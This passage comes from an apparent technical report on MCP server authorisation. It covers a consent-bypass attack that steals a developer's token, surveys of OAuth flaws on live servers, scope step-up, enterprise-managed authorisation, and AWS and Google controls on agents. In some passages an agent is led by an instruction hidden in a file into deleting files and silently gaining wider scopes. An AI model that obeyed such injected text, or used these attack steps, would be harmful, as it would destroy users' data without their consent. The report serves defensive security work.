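1. The developer connects a coding agent and consents on the storage service's page. The service leaves a cookie in the browser, which records that this user has approved the protocol server's fixed ID.
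2. An attacker registers a new client with the protocol server and gives a redirect address under the attacker's control.
3. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. The developer clicks on it. The protocol server passes the browser to the storage service, which finds the cookie, recognises the fixed ID and skips its consent page.
5. The protocol server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the storage tools as the developer.

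The other safeguards don't stop this attack. The PKCE check passes because the attacker began the login, and the token has the right issuer and audience. The storage service can identify only one client, so it treats the request as part of an arrangement that the developer approved.

The attack needs all four conditions: the fixed ID, open registration, the remembered consent, and a protocol server that has no consent step of its own. MCP removes the last by requiring the protocol server to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user on to the storage service. For a new client, the server must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it will have at the storage service, and the redirect address. If the server remembers approvals with a cookie, the cookie must name the particular client, because one that recorded only that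 the user had consented would let an attacker's client skip this page too.

The move away from dynamic registration reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the attack still works against servers that support the old method. In principle, an attacker could also publish a metadata document on their own domain that lists their own redirect address. A protocol server that accepts documents from any domain therefore needs the same consent page.

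### How the rules changed

Few of these protections existed when people began to publish MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues trace the first four revisions, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what the fifth added:

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No compulsory authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for HTTP connections; dynamic registration recommended |
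| June 2025 | Protected resource metadata, the `resource` parameter and the audience check |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents preferred; dynamic registration kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Issuer check; client credentials tied to one issuer; dynamic registration deprecated |

Authorisation is optional under the Model Context Protocol project's June 2025 text. Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from March 2025, but that describes only the method a server should use if it authorises callers.

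A server built exactly to the April 2025 instructions would have had open registration, and MCP would not have required it to check a token's audience. The server stays that way until somebody updates it. Tabata stresses that the July 2026 revision only refined a system whose main parts were already in place.

Older methods will stay in use for some time. MCP now keeps a deprecated feature for at least twelve months, so it can't remove dynamic registration from the standard before July 2027. On the day the new revision was released, Anthropic was still extending support for it across its products. The Model Context Protocol project's draft of the next revision already moves to a newer version of the metadata document standard.

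### What Zhou and colleagues found on live servers

Zhou and colleagues found that, of the 7,973 live remote servers they studied, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used static tokens or API keys. A static key can block callers who don't have it, but it provides no standard way for a user to log in and consent.

Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database. Its owner had meant it for internal use and had forgotten to add authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

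The researchers then tested how well servers with OAuth carry out the login. They used Visual Studio Code's Copilot as the client, recorded its traffic, and sent altered requests to see which ones the login services accepted. They confirmed each flaw by hand. Every one of the 119 servers they tested had at least one of these nine:

| Category | Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|---|
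| Dynamic registration | Malicious registration | Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| Dynamic registration | Blind client trust | The login service accepts an identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorisation | Layer inconsistency | The first login requires PKCE, but the second, at the underlying service, omits it | 12 |
| Delegated authorisation | Nested context pollution | An attacker can change a redirect address that travels inside the second login | 7 |
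| Open client environment | PKCE downgrade | The login service accepts a request with no challenge, or with an unhashed one | 81 |
| Open client environment | Consent page bypass | The user never sees the redirect address | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Open redirect | The login service accepts a redirect address other than the registered one | 28 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Weak state | The random value that ties a login to its browser session is missing or predictable | 3 |
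| Common OAuth mistakes | Code replay | An authorisation code works more than once | 6 |

The paper reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335. By category, registration flaws affected 115 servers (96.6%), open-client flaws 102 (85.7%), common mistakes 34 (28.6%) and delegated-authorisation flaws 18 (15.1%).

The 96.6% figure needs the most care because the researchers selected servers that advertised automatic registration, the feature that failed. Their method required it, so they kept only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised it, 46% of the total. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication, 7 that skipped the user's part of the login, and 573 that they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. The remaining 119 make up about 5% of the OAuth servers, and the selection excluded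 many of the better-guarded ones.

Accepting any redirect address from an anonymous caller is also close to what open registration is for, since a login service can't know every client in advance. The harm depends on what the user sees next. If the consent page shows that the code will go to an unfamiliar site, a careful user can refuse, but on 72 servers the page didn't show the address. Open registration combined with an uninformative page is more serious than either alone. The paper doesn't report how many servers had both, but at least 67 must have, since 114 of the 119 had the first and 72 had the second.

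The PKCE result also needs qualifying. An MCP client that follows the rules always sends a hashed challenge, and a login service that accepts requests without one may still check it when a client sends it. The weakness matters when an attacker can write or alter the login request. In one of the paper's cases, an attacker removes the challenge from a link, replaces the redirect address, and gets a user to click. The missing PKCE made this theft simpler, but the open redirect was decisive, because an attacker who writes the whole link could also have included their own challenge.

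The rarest category best shows what can go wrong between two hops. One affected server lets agents manage database projects and change their structure. The protocol server had to keep the address where it would send the browser after the user logged in to the underlying service, so it encoded that address in an unsigned value in the link. An attacker could decode the value, replace the address and send the link to a user. After a genuine login, the server sent the user's code to the altered address. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers store the address themselves and put only a meaningless reference in the link.

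The researchers used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. Vendors' confirmations support their findings, and the work led to nine CVE identifiers (numbers in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). Seven concern open registration.

OAuth is often implemented poorly outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and a PKCE downgrade worked against 43% of those that supported PKCE. The comparable figure for the MCP sample is 68%. The samples differ too much to quantify the gap, but some flaws among MCP servers were to be expected.

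The study appeared in May 2026, two months before the latest revision, so it can't show whether clients now check the issuer or whether servers are giving up dynamic registration. A larger gap is that none of the nine flaws concerns what the protocol server does with a token it receives. Nearly all of them concern how a client gets one. The researchers never sent a server a token meant for a different server, so the study doesn't measure how many servers perform the audience check, which both the security of the token and the ban on passthrough depend on.

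### Why a second study found far less OAuth

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla, an independent security researcher, collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories, package registries, MCP directories and internet search engines. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and 414 of them went through the full set of tests.

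Padilla's 91.8% counts servers without OAuth, which may still require an API key, while the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues counts only open servers. Adding Zhou and colleagues' static-key servers gives 69.55% without OAuth, which is the figure to compare with Padilla's. Padilla blurs the distinction in the discussion by referring to "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers". In a separate count from the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential, well below Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%.

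Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the way Padilla confirmed a server. The scanner sent an MCP greeting without a credential and counted the server only if it returned a success status. Servers that returned an authentication error stayed on the candidate list but were not tested further. A server that follows MCP's authorisation flow should refuse a first request without a token, so the scan excluded many of the servers that use OAuth as intended and measured OAuth use only among the rest. Zhou and colleagues kept servers that required credentials and recorded which kind. Their 30.45% is the better estimate of how common OAuth is on public servers, because Padilla's result covers only servers that accept a greeting without a credential.

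Those servers can still be dangerous. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without authentication. The number is an estimate, because the scanner recognised many of the tools by names such as `run_command` and Padilla sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. In a confirmed case, a document-processing server had a tool that fetched any address a caller supplied. When Padilla pointed it at the cloud's credential service, the response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison address. Padilla took this delay as proof that the server could reach the service, but the evidence is indirect because Padilla did not retrieve any credentials. The maintainers nevertheless restricted the tool to approved sites.

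Padilla also found that 193 (41.6%) of the 464 servers confirmed by the third scan on 21 July were missing from the fourth scan three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished software, test runs and developers' laptops. Some of the missing servers may have been only briefly unreachable, since one failed scan counted as a disappearance. A server would also have dropped out of the count if its owner had added a login in those three days.

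Even with less turnover, any such census would describe only the servers online when it was taken. Turnover also complicates repairs, since a faulty server can disappear before its owner receives the warning and return at a new address with the same fault. The most exposed servers lasted longer, with only 9 of the 41 that Padilla rated critical gone after three days.

Neither study could reach internal servers behind company firewalls. These servers may be safer, because a company can put its existing login system in front of every one, or less safe, because a builder who trusts the firewall has less reason to check tokens. The customer database that Zhou and colleagues found by chance was an internal server, and they could find it only because it was reachable from outside.

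## Who sets the scopes of an agent's token, and how can they be widened later?

A token's scopes determine how much it allows, so a token that passes every check on its issuer and audience can still allow far more than the task needs. The protocol server names or publishes scopes, the client chooses which to request, and the authorisation server issues some or all of them once a user or an administrator has agreed.

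Suppose the storage server defines two scopes, broader than those in the earlier example token. `files:read` covers listing and reading, and `files:write` covers writing and deleting. Each applies to all three buckets and so covers six of the developer's twelve action-bucket pairs.

### How a client picks its first scopes

An MCP client may connect to a server that its makers have never heard of, so it can't know what `files:write` permits there or whether the task will need it. Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification gives clients a fixed order to follow:

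1. If the server's first refusal, the 401 response, names scopes, the client requests those.
2. If it names none, the client requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's protected resource metadata.
3. If that list doesn't exist either, the client requests no particular scopes and leaves the choice to the authorisation server.

Servers should name scopes in the 401 response, but they don't have to. When a server leaves them out, every new client requests the scopes in the server's published list. If the storage server lists only `files:read`, the client requests six pairs. If the builder adds `files:write`, which the server also supports, the client requests all twelve before the agent has attempted anything. An agent that only needs to look up file dates then holds a token that can delete customer backups.

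According to the specification, the `scopes_supported` list should contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, although its name suggests a full catalogue. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists publishing every scope in it as a common mistake. In the guidance's example, an attacker who takes a token from a log or a machine's memory gains access to files, databases and administrative functions because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all.

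The reason for the second rule is that general-purpose clients "typically lack domain-specific knowledge" about individual scopes. This explanation appeared in the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification and has since moved to the security guidance. If a client requests all the scopes, the authorisation server and the user can decide at the consent page which to grant. The guidance describes this as consistent with least privilege, but that holds only if the list is short or somebody trims the request. With a long list, the decision falls to a user who may not understand the scopes and can often only accept or refuse the whole request.

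### One step-up exchange from start to finish

Suppose the storage server names only `files:read` at first. The developer approves it, and the agent lists the files in build-temp and picks out the old ones. Deleting them takes a step-up authorisation, a request for further scopes at the moment an operation first needs them:

1. The client sends the `delete_file` call with its `files:read` token.
2. The server finds that the token is valid but doesn't cover deletion. It returns a 403 response that names the missing scope (the address of the metadata file is left out here):

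```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write"
```

3. The client combines the named scope with the scopes it requested before: {`files:read`} ∪ {`files:write`} = {`files:read`, `files:write`}.
4. The client opens the login page again and requests both scopes. The developer approves, and the login service issues a new token.
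5. The client repeats the `delete_file` call with the new token, and the server deletes the file.

If the server still refuses, the client should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as final. When an operation needs several scopes, the server should name them all in one response so that the user doesn't have to approve them one at a time. A client that isn't acting for a user, such as one running a nightly job, may give up at step 2.

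The union in step 3 is new in the July 2026 revision. It fixes a fault that Soormally describes in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* and encountered while building a server at the software company WunderGraph. The server had one tool for reading employee records and another for changing them, each with its own scope. Soormally connected the example client from MCP's official TypeScript development kit. When the write tool returned a 403 response, the client requested the write scope in place of the read scope. The next read failed, the client swapped the scopes back, and the browser kept opening new consent pages without end.

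The November 2025 revision was meant to prevent such losses by having servers repeat the scopes a client already held. Soormally objected that a server would then have to keep track of each client's history, whereas under the underlying OAuth standard it names only the scopes that the requested resource needs. In the July revision, as Soormally proposed, the server names the scopes for one operation and the client keeps track of the rest.

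Not every client has handled step-up. A bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, describes a client that displayed the error but offered no way to approve the extra scope. The user had to log out and consent again from the beginning.

Approval in a step-up also doesn't necessarily prove that the developer gave it. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, points out that MCP's flow covers what a token may do, not how recently a person proved their identity. If the login service still remembers the developer's earlier login, anyone at their unlocked laptop could approve `files:write`.

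### Why scopes accumulate

Let *R*ₙ be the set of scopes the client requests at its *n*th step-up, and *C*ₙ the set the server has just named. The union rule is then:

*R*ₙ = *R*ₙ₋₁ ∪ *C*ₙ

A union only adds scopes, so the request never gets smaller. If the developer approves deletion on Monday and asks the agent only to summarise some files on Tuesday, Tuesday's token still permits deletion. After a few months of varied work, the client requests every scope that any past task has needed, and the resulting token may be almost as broad as the one step-up was supposed to avoid.

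Read literally, the rule also puts scopes the user has declined back on the consent page, because the union starts from the scopes the client previously *requested*, not just those the user granted. Another passage in the specification refers to scopes "previously granted", which would avoid this. Under the security guidance, clients should also remember recent refusals so that they don't keep asking.

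Token expiry does little to reverse the growth in scopes. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but the client's next token can have the same scopes. If the login service has issued a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, the client can replace the old token without asking the user.

The authorisation server may issue a token with fewer scopes than the client requested, and protocol servers should accept such tokens under the Model Context Protocol guidance. But somebody has to decide which scopes to leave out, and the client may request them again at the next step-up.

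Starting a fresh session for each task addresses the cause more directly. The host could discard both the token and its record of earlier requests, then begin again with `files:read`. The specification does not require this or define when a client should discard that record. Even then, a copy of the old token stays usable until it expires or the login service revokes it, and the user faces another consent page with each new session. Fitting permissions to a single task would limit access further, but someone would first have to work out what each task needs.

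### How Cloudflare lets users grant less

In April 2026, Cloudflare, which runs websites' network infrastructure and hosts programs, let users choose which accounts an application may reach and let them revoke its access at any time (*Improved OAuth experience for consent and management*, 2026). By September, users could also decline individual scopes.

MCP servers were one reason for the change. Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez explain in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* that a server may request broad permissions because an agent could in theory use them all, although most users wouldn't want it to have them. Developers can now mark scopes as required or optional. In the announcement's example, an application requests scopes to read the user's details, change hosted programs, change a data store and read the settings of web domains. The developer marks the last two as optional,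 so the user can decline either or both, and the token contains only the scopes the user approved. If the application later requests just two of the four scopes, the consent page shows only those two.

The defaults still favour broad access. Every scope is required unless the developer marks it as optional, and optional scopes start selected, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*. A user who approves the request without changing the selection therefore grants everything it asks for. A "Read Only" template makes it easier to choose narrower access. Cloudflare also applied optional scopes to its own API's MCP server. At first, if the agent later needed a scope the user had declined, the user had to reauthorise the client by hand.

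On 19 October, Cloudflare (2026) added step-up authorisation to that server. Users can choose "Minimal" on the consent page when they connect. When a tool call first needs a scope the user hasn't granted, the server identifies the missing scope, and clients that support step-up ask the user to approve it. The new scope is added to those the user has already granted.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* notes that GitHub, Google and Microsoft already offered forms of partial consent. Cloudflare's version also lets developers decide which scopes users may decline. This stops users from declining a scope the application needs, but a developer can also mark every scope as required, so that users must accept all or nothing. InfoQ recommends requiring read access and making write access optional. An agent should then check which scopes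 it received and stop if one is missing, rather than try to work around the refusal.

The number of users who choose the narrower option is unclear. Vargas and colleagues report more than a million authorisations of third-party applications since June, but that figure covers all kinds of applications and comes from before users had the choice.

### The cost of asking repeatedly

Smaller grants mean more prompts, and prompts can fail in two ways. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, users turn away from consent pages that list too many scopes. Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* describes consent fatigue, in which users who see constant prompts approve them blindly. If a server's builder splits up the scopes to shorten each page, users may just approve more pages without reading them. Neither source measures how often either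 reaction occurs, but the habit of choosing "Always Allow" for tool calls, which Invariant Labs described, suggests that blind approval is a real risk.

Under the guidance, a server can name only the scopes that the current operation needs, add related scopes that users commonly need together, or also include scopes it expects the client to need soon. The guidance recommends the second option. For the clean-up, a server with finer scopes might request permission to list and delete in the same prompt, since people almost always list old files before deleting them. But the guidance also warns against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts, and it leaves builders to decide which scopes the client will need soon and which are unrelated.

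If a company's 200 employees each connect to 12 servers, they make 2,400 separate consent decisions before the first step-up. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, calls repeated prompts one of the biggest complaints about MCP in companies. Security teams can't apply a consistent policy when each employee decides alone, and an employee may connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

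### From a company login to an access token

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, which handles single sign-on (one login for all of an employee's work applications). An administrator approves a server once for a group of employees, and their clients then connect to it without a consent page.

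The extension relies on a signed token called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. JWT (JSON Web Token) is a common format for signed tokens. Suppose the developer's agent needs to post a message in Slack. With the values from Slack's *Enterprise-managed authorization*, the process runs as follows:

1. The developer signs in to the agent through the company's identity provider. The client receives an ID token, which identifies the developer.
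2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests an ID-JAG for Slack. It asks for two scopes, `chat:write` and `reactions:read`.
3. The identity provider checks the request against the administrator's policy, which can depend on the developer's role, the groups they belong to and the client they use. It can refuse outright or grant less than the client requested. In this case it grants only `chat:write` and returns an ID-JAG that expires after 300 seconds.
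4. The client presents the ID-JAG to Slack's authorisation server. That server checks the signature, confirms that the ID-JAG names it as the audience and that the right client is presenting it, and matches the developer to a Slack account.
5. Slack's authorisation server issues an access token with `chat:write`, which lasts about an hour. The client uses it to call Slack's MCP server.

The developer sees only the first step. The client can't use the ID-JAG to access the MCP server, only to obtain an access token. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) explains that the client may present the same ID-JAG again until it expires, but only to the authorisation server named in it. The authorisation server in step 4 can also apply its own rules, so Slack can refuse access even if the identity provider has approved it.

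As with a gateway, an administrator can end a departing employee's access in one place. The identity provider then stops issuing new ID-JAGs, but access tokens already issued keep working because the identity provider isn't involved in the calls themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes revocation as "taking effect immediately" across all clients, which is true only of new ID-JAGs. With Slack's example values, a client that obtained an ID-JAG just before the revocation could exchange it five minutes later for a token that lasts an hour. Access would then continue for up to 65 minutes after the revocation, unless Slack cancelled the token separately.

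The method works only if the client and the server's authorisation server already trust the same identity provider. According to WorkOS, the ID-JAG draft recommends the method only for clients that can keep a secret and directs all others to the ordinary consent page, so most builders will have to support both.

Adoption is still early. At launch, Carleton listed Okta as the first supported identity provider. The listed clients included Claude and Visual Studio Code, and the servers came from seven companies, among them Asana, Atlassian and Figma. The ID-JAG is still a draft at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. Keycloak, an open-source identity system, has an experimental feature for accepting ID-JAGs, but the project advises against using that feature in production.

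### What users and administrators know and control

The two kinds of approval put the decision in front of people with different information:

| | User at a consent page | Administrator of the identity provider |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | The task at hand and the data it involves | Employees' roles and groups, and which servers the company has approved |
| Often doesn't know | Company policy and the exact reach of a scope | What the employee wants the agent to do today |
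| Controls | Whether to connect, with which account, and sometimes which scopes to drop | Which people and clients may reach which servers, and with which scopes |
| Decides | At connection and at each step-up | In advance, for whole groups |
| Can revoke | Their own connections, usually service by service | Everyone's connections, from one place |

The administrator is better placed to decide which servers employees may use at all. A developer has little basis for judging whether a vendor meets the company's security rules, and 200 hurried decisions are unlikely to be better than one careful one. But a careless central decision applies to everyone in the group at once, and employees no longer see the page where one of them might have noticed that a request was too broad.

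Central approval may also let step-up authorisation proceed without asking the user for consent. Suppose company policy allows developers `files:write`, but the agent's token has only `files:read`. When the agent tries to delete a file and the server returns a 403 response, the client can request a new ID-JAG with both scopes, and the identity provider will approve it under the existing policy. The agent then gets a wider token without anyone seeing a consent prompt. If a malicious instruction in a document caused the deletion attempt, the developer can't stop it at that step, although the host may still ask for approval of the tool call.

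The administrator can't make up for this by watching what happens next. WorkOS cites the extension's own security considerations, according to which the identity provider can't see the traffic between client and server. SecureAuth's *Your IdP authorized the connection not the action* makes the same criticism. Both companies sell identity products and have an interest in pointing out gaps, but the process above supports their criticism, since the identity provider's part ends at step 3.

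### Why a scope is a coarse limit

Better-informed approval still can't make a scope more precise than its definition. The clean-up needs only two pairs, but the number it receives depends on how the storage server's builder has divided the scopes:

| Scopes in the token | Pairs covered | Enough for the clean-up? |
|---|---|---|
| `files:read` | 6 | No |
| `files:read`, `files:write` | 12 | Yes |
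| `files:list`, `files:delete` | 6 | Yes |
| `files:list:build-temp`, `files:delete:build-temp` | 2 | Yes |

If the only scopes are `files:read` and `files:write`, the smallest grant that lets the agent finish the job covers everything. The last design can grant exactly the access the job needs, but it requires a separate scope for every action on every bucket. Three buckets need 12 scopes, and a company with 500 buckets would need 2,000, too many to review on a consent page.

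Deployed services therefore tend to use broad scopes. *Announcing more granular OAuth client scopes*, from the customer-support software company Zendesk, describes a scope called `tickets:write` that covers both adding a comment to a ticket and permanently deleting it. An agent that drafts replies to customers would need the same scope as one that deletes tickets. This scope is still narrower than Zendesk's general `write` scope, which covers all data.

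Some services limit which resources a token can reach separately from which actions it allows. Atlassian's *Resource-Restricted Tokens for OAuth 2.0 (3LO) Apps* (2026) lets developers of new applications opt in to tokens that work only on the site a user selects, and Cloudflare's choice of accounts has a similar effect. For the storage server, restricting a token to build-temp would reduce the pairs covered by `files:read` and `files:write` together from twelve to four without adding a scope. The token could still delete every file in that bucket, including this morning's builds.

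The protocol server therefore has to check each action as well as the token. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, it is a mistake to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient without further authorisation logic on the server. Even the scope check isn't automatic. In sample code from Cloudflare's developer documentation, a comment beside the list of required scopes reads "Advertised, not enforced", and the builder has to write the test that compares them with the token.

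The same documentation shows two ways to also check the user's own permissions. A tool can check them when the agent calls it and, if the user lacks permission, return an error that the model can explain to the user. Alternatively, the server can leave the tool out of the list it sends to users who lack the permission, so the model isn't shown the tool and can't try to call it.

For `delete_file`, the storage server could check that the developer may delete from the bucket named in the call, that the file is more than 30 days old, and that the agent hasn't already deleted an unusual number of files in the past hour. Between them, the call, the token and the server's own records contain this information, but not the purpose of the deletion. A call prompted by the developer's request can have the same tool name, arguments and valid token as one prompted by an instruction hidden in a file.

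## How do cloud platforms limit what agents can do through their protocol servers?

A cloud platform has even less information than the protocol server about the purpose of a deletion, but a provider that runs the server itself can tell which requests came through it. AWS labels these requests and leaves the underlying service to allow or deny them. Google Cloud requires a permission to call tools in addition to the service's own permission.

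### How AWS marks requests from its own servers

AWS launched four managed servers in preview at the end of 2025. One, the AWS MCP Server, covers AWS as a whole. The others cover EKS and ECS, two services that run applications packaged in containers, and the machine-learning service SageMaker. According to AWS, all its managed servers add the same two context keys to the requests they forward:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for a request that came through any AWS-managed protocol server.
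- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the particular server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` or `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

According to the AWS user guide (2026), when the developer's agent tries to delete a file, the AWS MCP Server checks the request's signature, adds the two keys and forwards the request to the storage service. The storage service then evaluates the developer's policies, including any conditions on the keys.

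AWS adds these context keys inside its own systems, so the agent can't forge them. It can forge some others, such as `aws:UserAgent`, which identifies the calling software. The caller writes that value, so AWS warns against using it to keep unauthorised parties out.

With the two keys, an administrator can restrict the agent without restricting the developer. This statement, added to the developer's role, denies deletion in two of the three buckets when the request comes through a managed server:

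```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:s3:::app-assets/*",
    "arn:aws:s3:::customer-backups/*"
  ],
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

This statement and other possible rules leave the following action-bucket pairs:

| Denied through AWS's managed servers | Pairs through those servers | Pairs on direct calls | Can the agent finish the clean-up through the server? |
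|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| Deletion in app-assets and customer-backups | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Deletion in every bucket | 9 | 12 | No |
| Everything except listing and deleting in build-temp | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| Everything | 0 | 12 | No |

AWS's sample policies deny deletion in every bucket, so the agent could find the old builds, but the developer would have to delete them. The nine remaining pairs also include writing to all three buckets. An agent with write access can replace a customer backup with an empty file, which is as bad as deleting it unless the bucket keeps earlier versions.

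### Signing in to the AWS server with OAuth

Since July 2026, clients have also been able to connect to the AWS MCP Server through OAuth, without the signing proxy. AWS's login service, AWS Sign-In, issues the tokens. According to AWS, a token doesn't add to the user's existing permissions, so the pairs in the table stay the same.

The OAuth route requires two extra permissions, one to authorise a client and one to create a token. Withholding them blocks only that route, because an agent can still use the proxy and signed requests. A company that wants to block the server altogether needs a rule based on the context keys.

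The OAuth permissions have their own context keys, which let an administrator restrict sign-in to approved clients, certain redirect addresses, or one type of login, for example by allowing browser logins but blocking those a program makes on its own. AWS says it also decides which agents may register themselves and publishes a list of accepted redirect addresses. This avoids the open registration that Zhou and colleagues found on most of the servers they tested. However, the list includes localhost, so one desktop program could still impersonate another.

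Another key, `aws:SignInSessionArn`, identifies the login session behind a request. If an agent misbehaves, an administrator can use this key to deny every request from its session. This works faster than revoking the session's refresh token, because existing access tokens remain valid for up to an hour after revocation.

### How Google Cloud's two permissions work

To make a call through one of Google's protocol servers on Google Cloud, the caller must hold `mcp.tools.call` on the project, the unit that groups a customer's resources, and the ordinary permission for the underlying operation. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* gives the example of a tool that fetches information about a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The call fails if the caller lacks either `mcp.tools.call` or the BigQuery permission to read that information.

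An administrator grants the first permission through a role called Tool User, as Google Cloud's *Access control with Identity and Access Management* explains. If *M* contains the pairs whose tools the caller may call, the effective permissions through Google's server are:

*E* = *M* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*

If the three buckets were on Google Cloud, the storage server might have four tools, `list_files`, `read_file`, `write_file` and `delete_file`, each accepting any bucket name. A developer without the Tool User role would get no pairs through the server, despite holding all twelve directly. With the role, the developer's agent would get all twelve. The designer's agent would get only two even with the role, because *U* would still contain only two pairs.

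Administrators can make the first permission depend on facts about the call, which Google calls attributes. They can use these in allow policies, which grant permissions, and in deny policies, which block them:

| Attribute | What it identifies | Allow policies | Deny policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| `resource.service` | The underlying service, such as BigQuery | Yes | Yes |
| `tool.name` | The tool | Yes | Yes |
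| `tool.isReadOnly` | Whether the tool only reads data | No | Yes |
| `request.auth.oauth.client_id` | The client application | No | Yes |

An administrator therefore can't directly grant access to read-only tools or allow tool calls from an approved coding agent, and must instead deny everything else. For example, Google's sample policy for a single approved client denies tool calls to all users unless the client's identifier matches.

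Google's sample read-only policy blocks every tool for which this condition is true:

```text
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The `false` inside the brackets is the default for tools with no label, so the policy blocks those too. In the example, `list_files` and `read_file` remain, which gives six pairs. The clean-up is impossible because the rule blocks `delete_file` in every bucket.

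An administrator could instead allow `list_files` and `delete_file` by name. This leaves a different set of six pairs, and the agent can finish the job. But it can also delete customer backups, because none of the four attributes identifies the bucket in the call. To limit the agent to the two pairs that the clean-up needs, the company could give it its own identity and allow that identity only to list and delete files in build-temp.

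### Where Google's controls stop

The read-only rule depends on the tools being labelled correctly. If Google marked a tool as read-only although one of its options changes data, the rule would allow a call using that option, and only the second permission could stop it. Google labels the tools on its own servers, so customers have to trust Google's labels rather than those of an unknown builder.

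A label also applies to a whole tool, and some tools can both read and write. If the storage server had a single tool that could run any operation, Google could not label it read-only. The rule would then block that tool's reads as well, and the agent would have no pairs instead of six. A read-only rule therefore works best on a server with many narrow tools.

Reading can do harm even when the label is correct. Under the read-only rule, the developer's agent can still open every file in customer-backups. A read-only rule on one server would stop the agent from publishing the files' contents through that server, but the agent could still pass the data to a tool on another server.

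Google Cloud lists several further limits:

- The attributes work only with `mcp.tools.call`. A deny policy can't combine them with a storage permission, so an administrator can't write the equivalent of AWS's rule against deleting certain files through a managed server.
- They can't control access to the server for Resource Manager, the service with which customers organise their projects.
- Conditions on the tool name or service don't appear in Google's web console, so administrators have to manage them from the command line.
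- Google's access rules can't control the use of protocol servers outside Google Cloud.

The last limit also affects Google's own data. If the developer installs another company's storage server on the laptop and gives it Google credentials, the server calls the storage API directly, bypassing Google's protocol servers. The developer's ordinary storage permissions still apply, but `mcp.tools.call` doesn't.

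### AWS's rules for resources and Google's rules for tools

| | AWS-managed servers | Google Cloud's servers |
|---|---|---|
| With no special rule | Callers can use all their existing AWS permissions | Callers without the Tool User role can't call tools |
| Can a rule for agents single out one bucket? | Yes | Not with the tool-call attributes |
| Can it single out one tool? | No, only the server | Yes |
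| Can it limit deletion without affecting direct calls? | Yes | Yes, by blocking the deletion tool |

Google's approach is safer when nobody has thought about agents, because a new user can't call tools until somebody grants the required role. AWS's approach takes less work at first and allows more precise limits later, but the agent has all of the developer's permissions until somebody writes a rule to deny some of them.

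AWS's initial design was closer to Google's. The preview of the AWS MCP Server had three separate permissions: one to use the server, one for read-only tools, and one for tools that could make changes. AWS dropped all three because customers wanted less configuration and wanted agents to work with their existing permissions.

AWS may add a second check for some customers. In March 2026, it announced plans to let companies reach its managed servers through private network connections, which would check authorisation before letting a request through. The change list that AWS (2025) started with the preview has no entry for this feature up to 30 September 2026.

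### Old denials that no longer block anything

According to AWS, the change from the preview design also disabled policy statements that use the three preview permissions, `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` and `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`. Companies could previously deny `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` to keep agents off the server, or `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` to limit them to reading.

Allow statements that use an old name are now unnecessary but harmless, whereas deny statements that use one are dangerous because they still appear to block agents from using the server but no longer do. AWS tells customers to replace these deny statements with a condition on the new context keys.

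Administrators also can't assume that every AWS server has changed in the same way. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* still lists three permissions specific to that server, which cover using the service, calling read-only tools and calling privileged tools. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon ECS MCP Service* also lists a separate group of permissions for the ECS server. When AWS announced the new model, it advised customers to check the documentation of each server they use.

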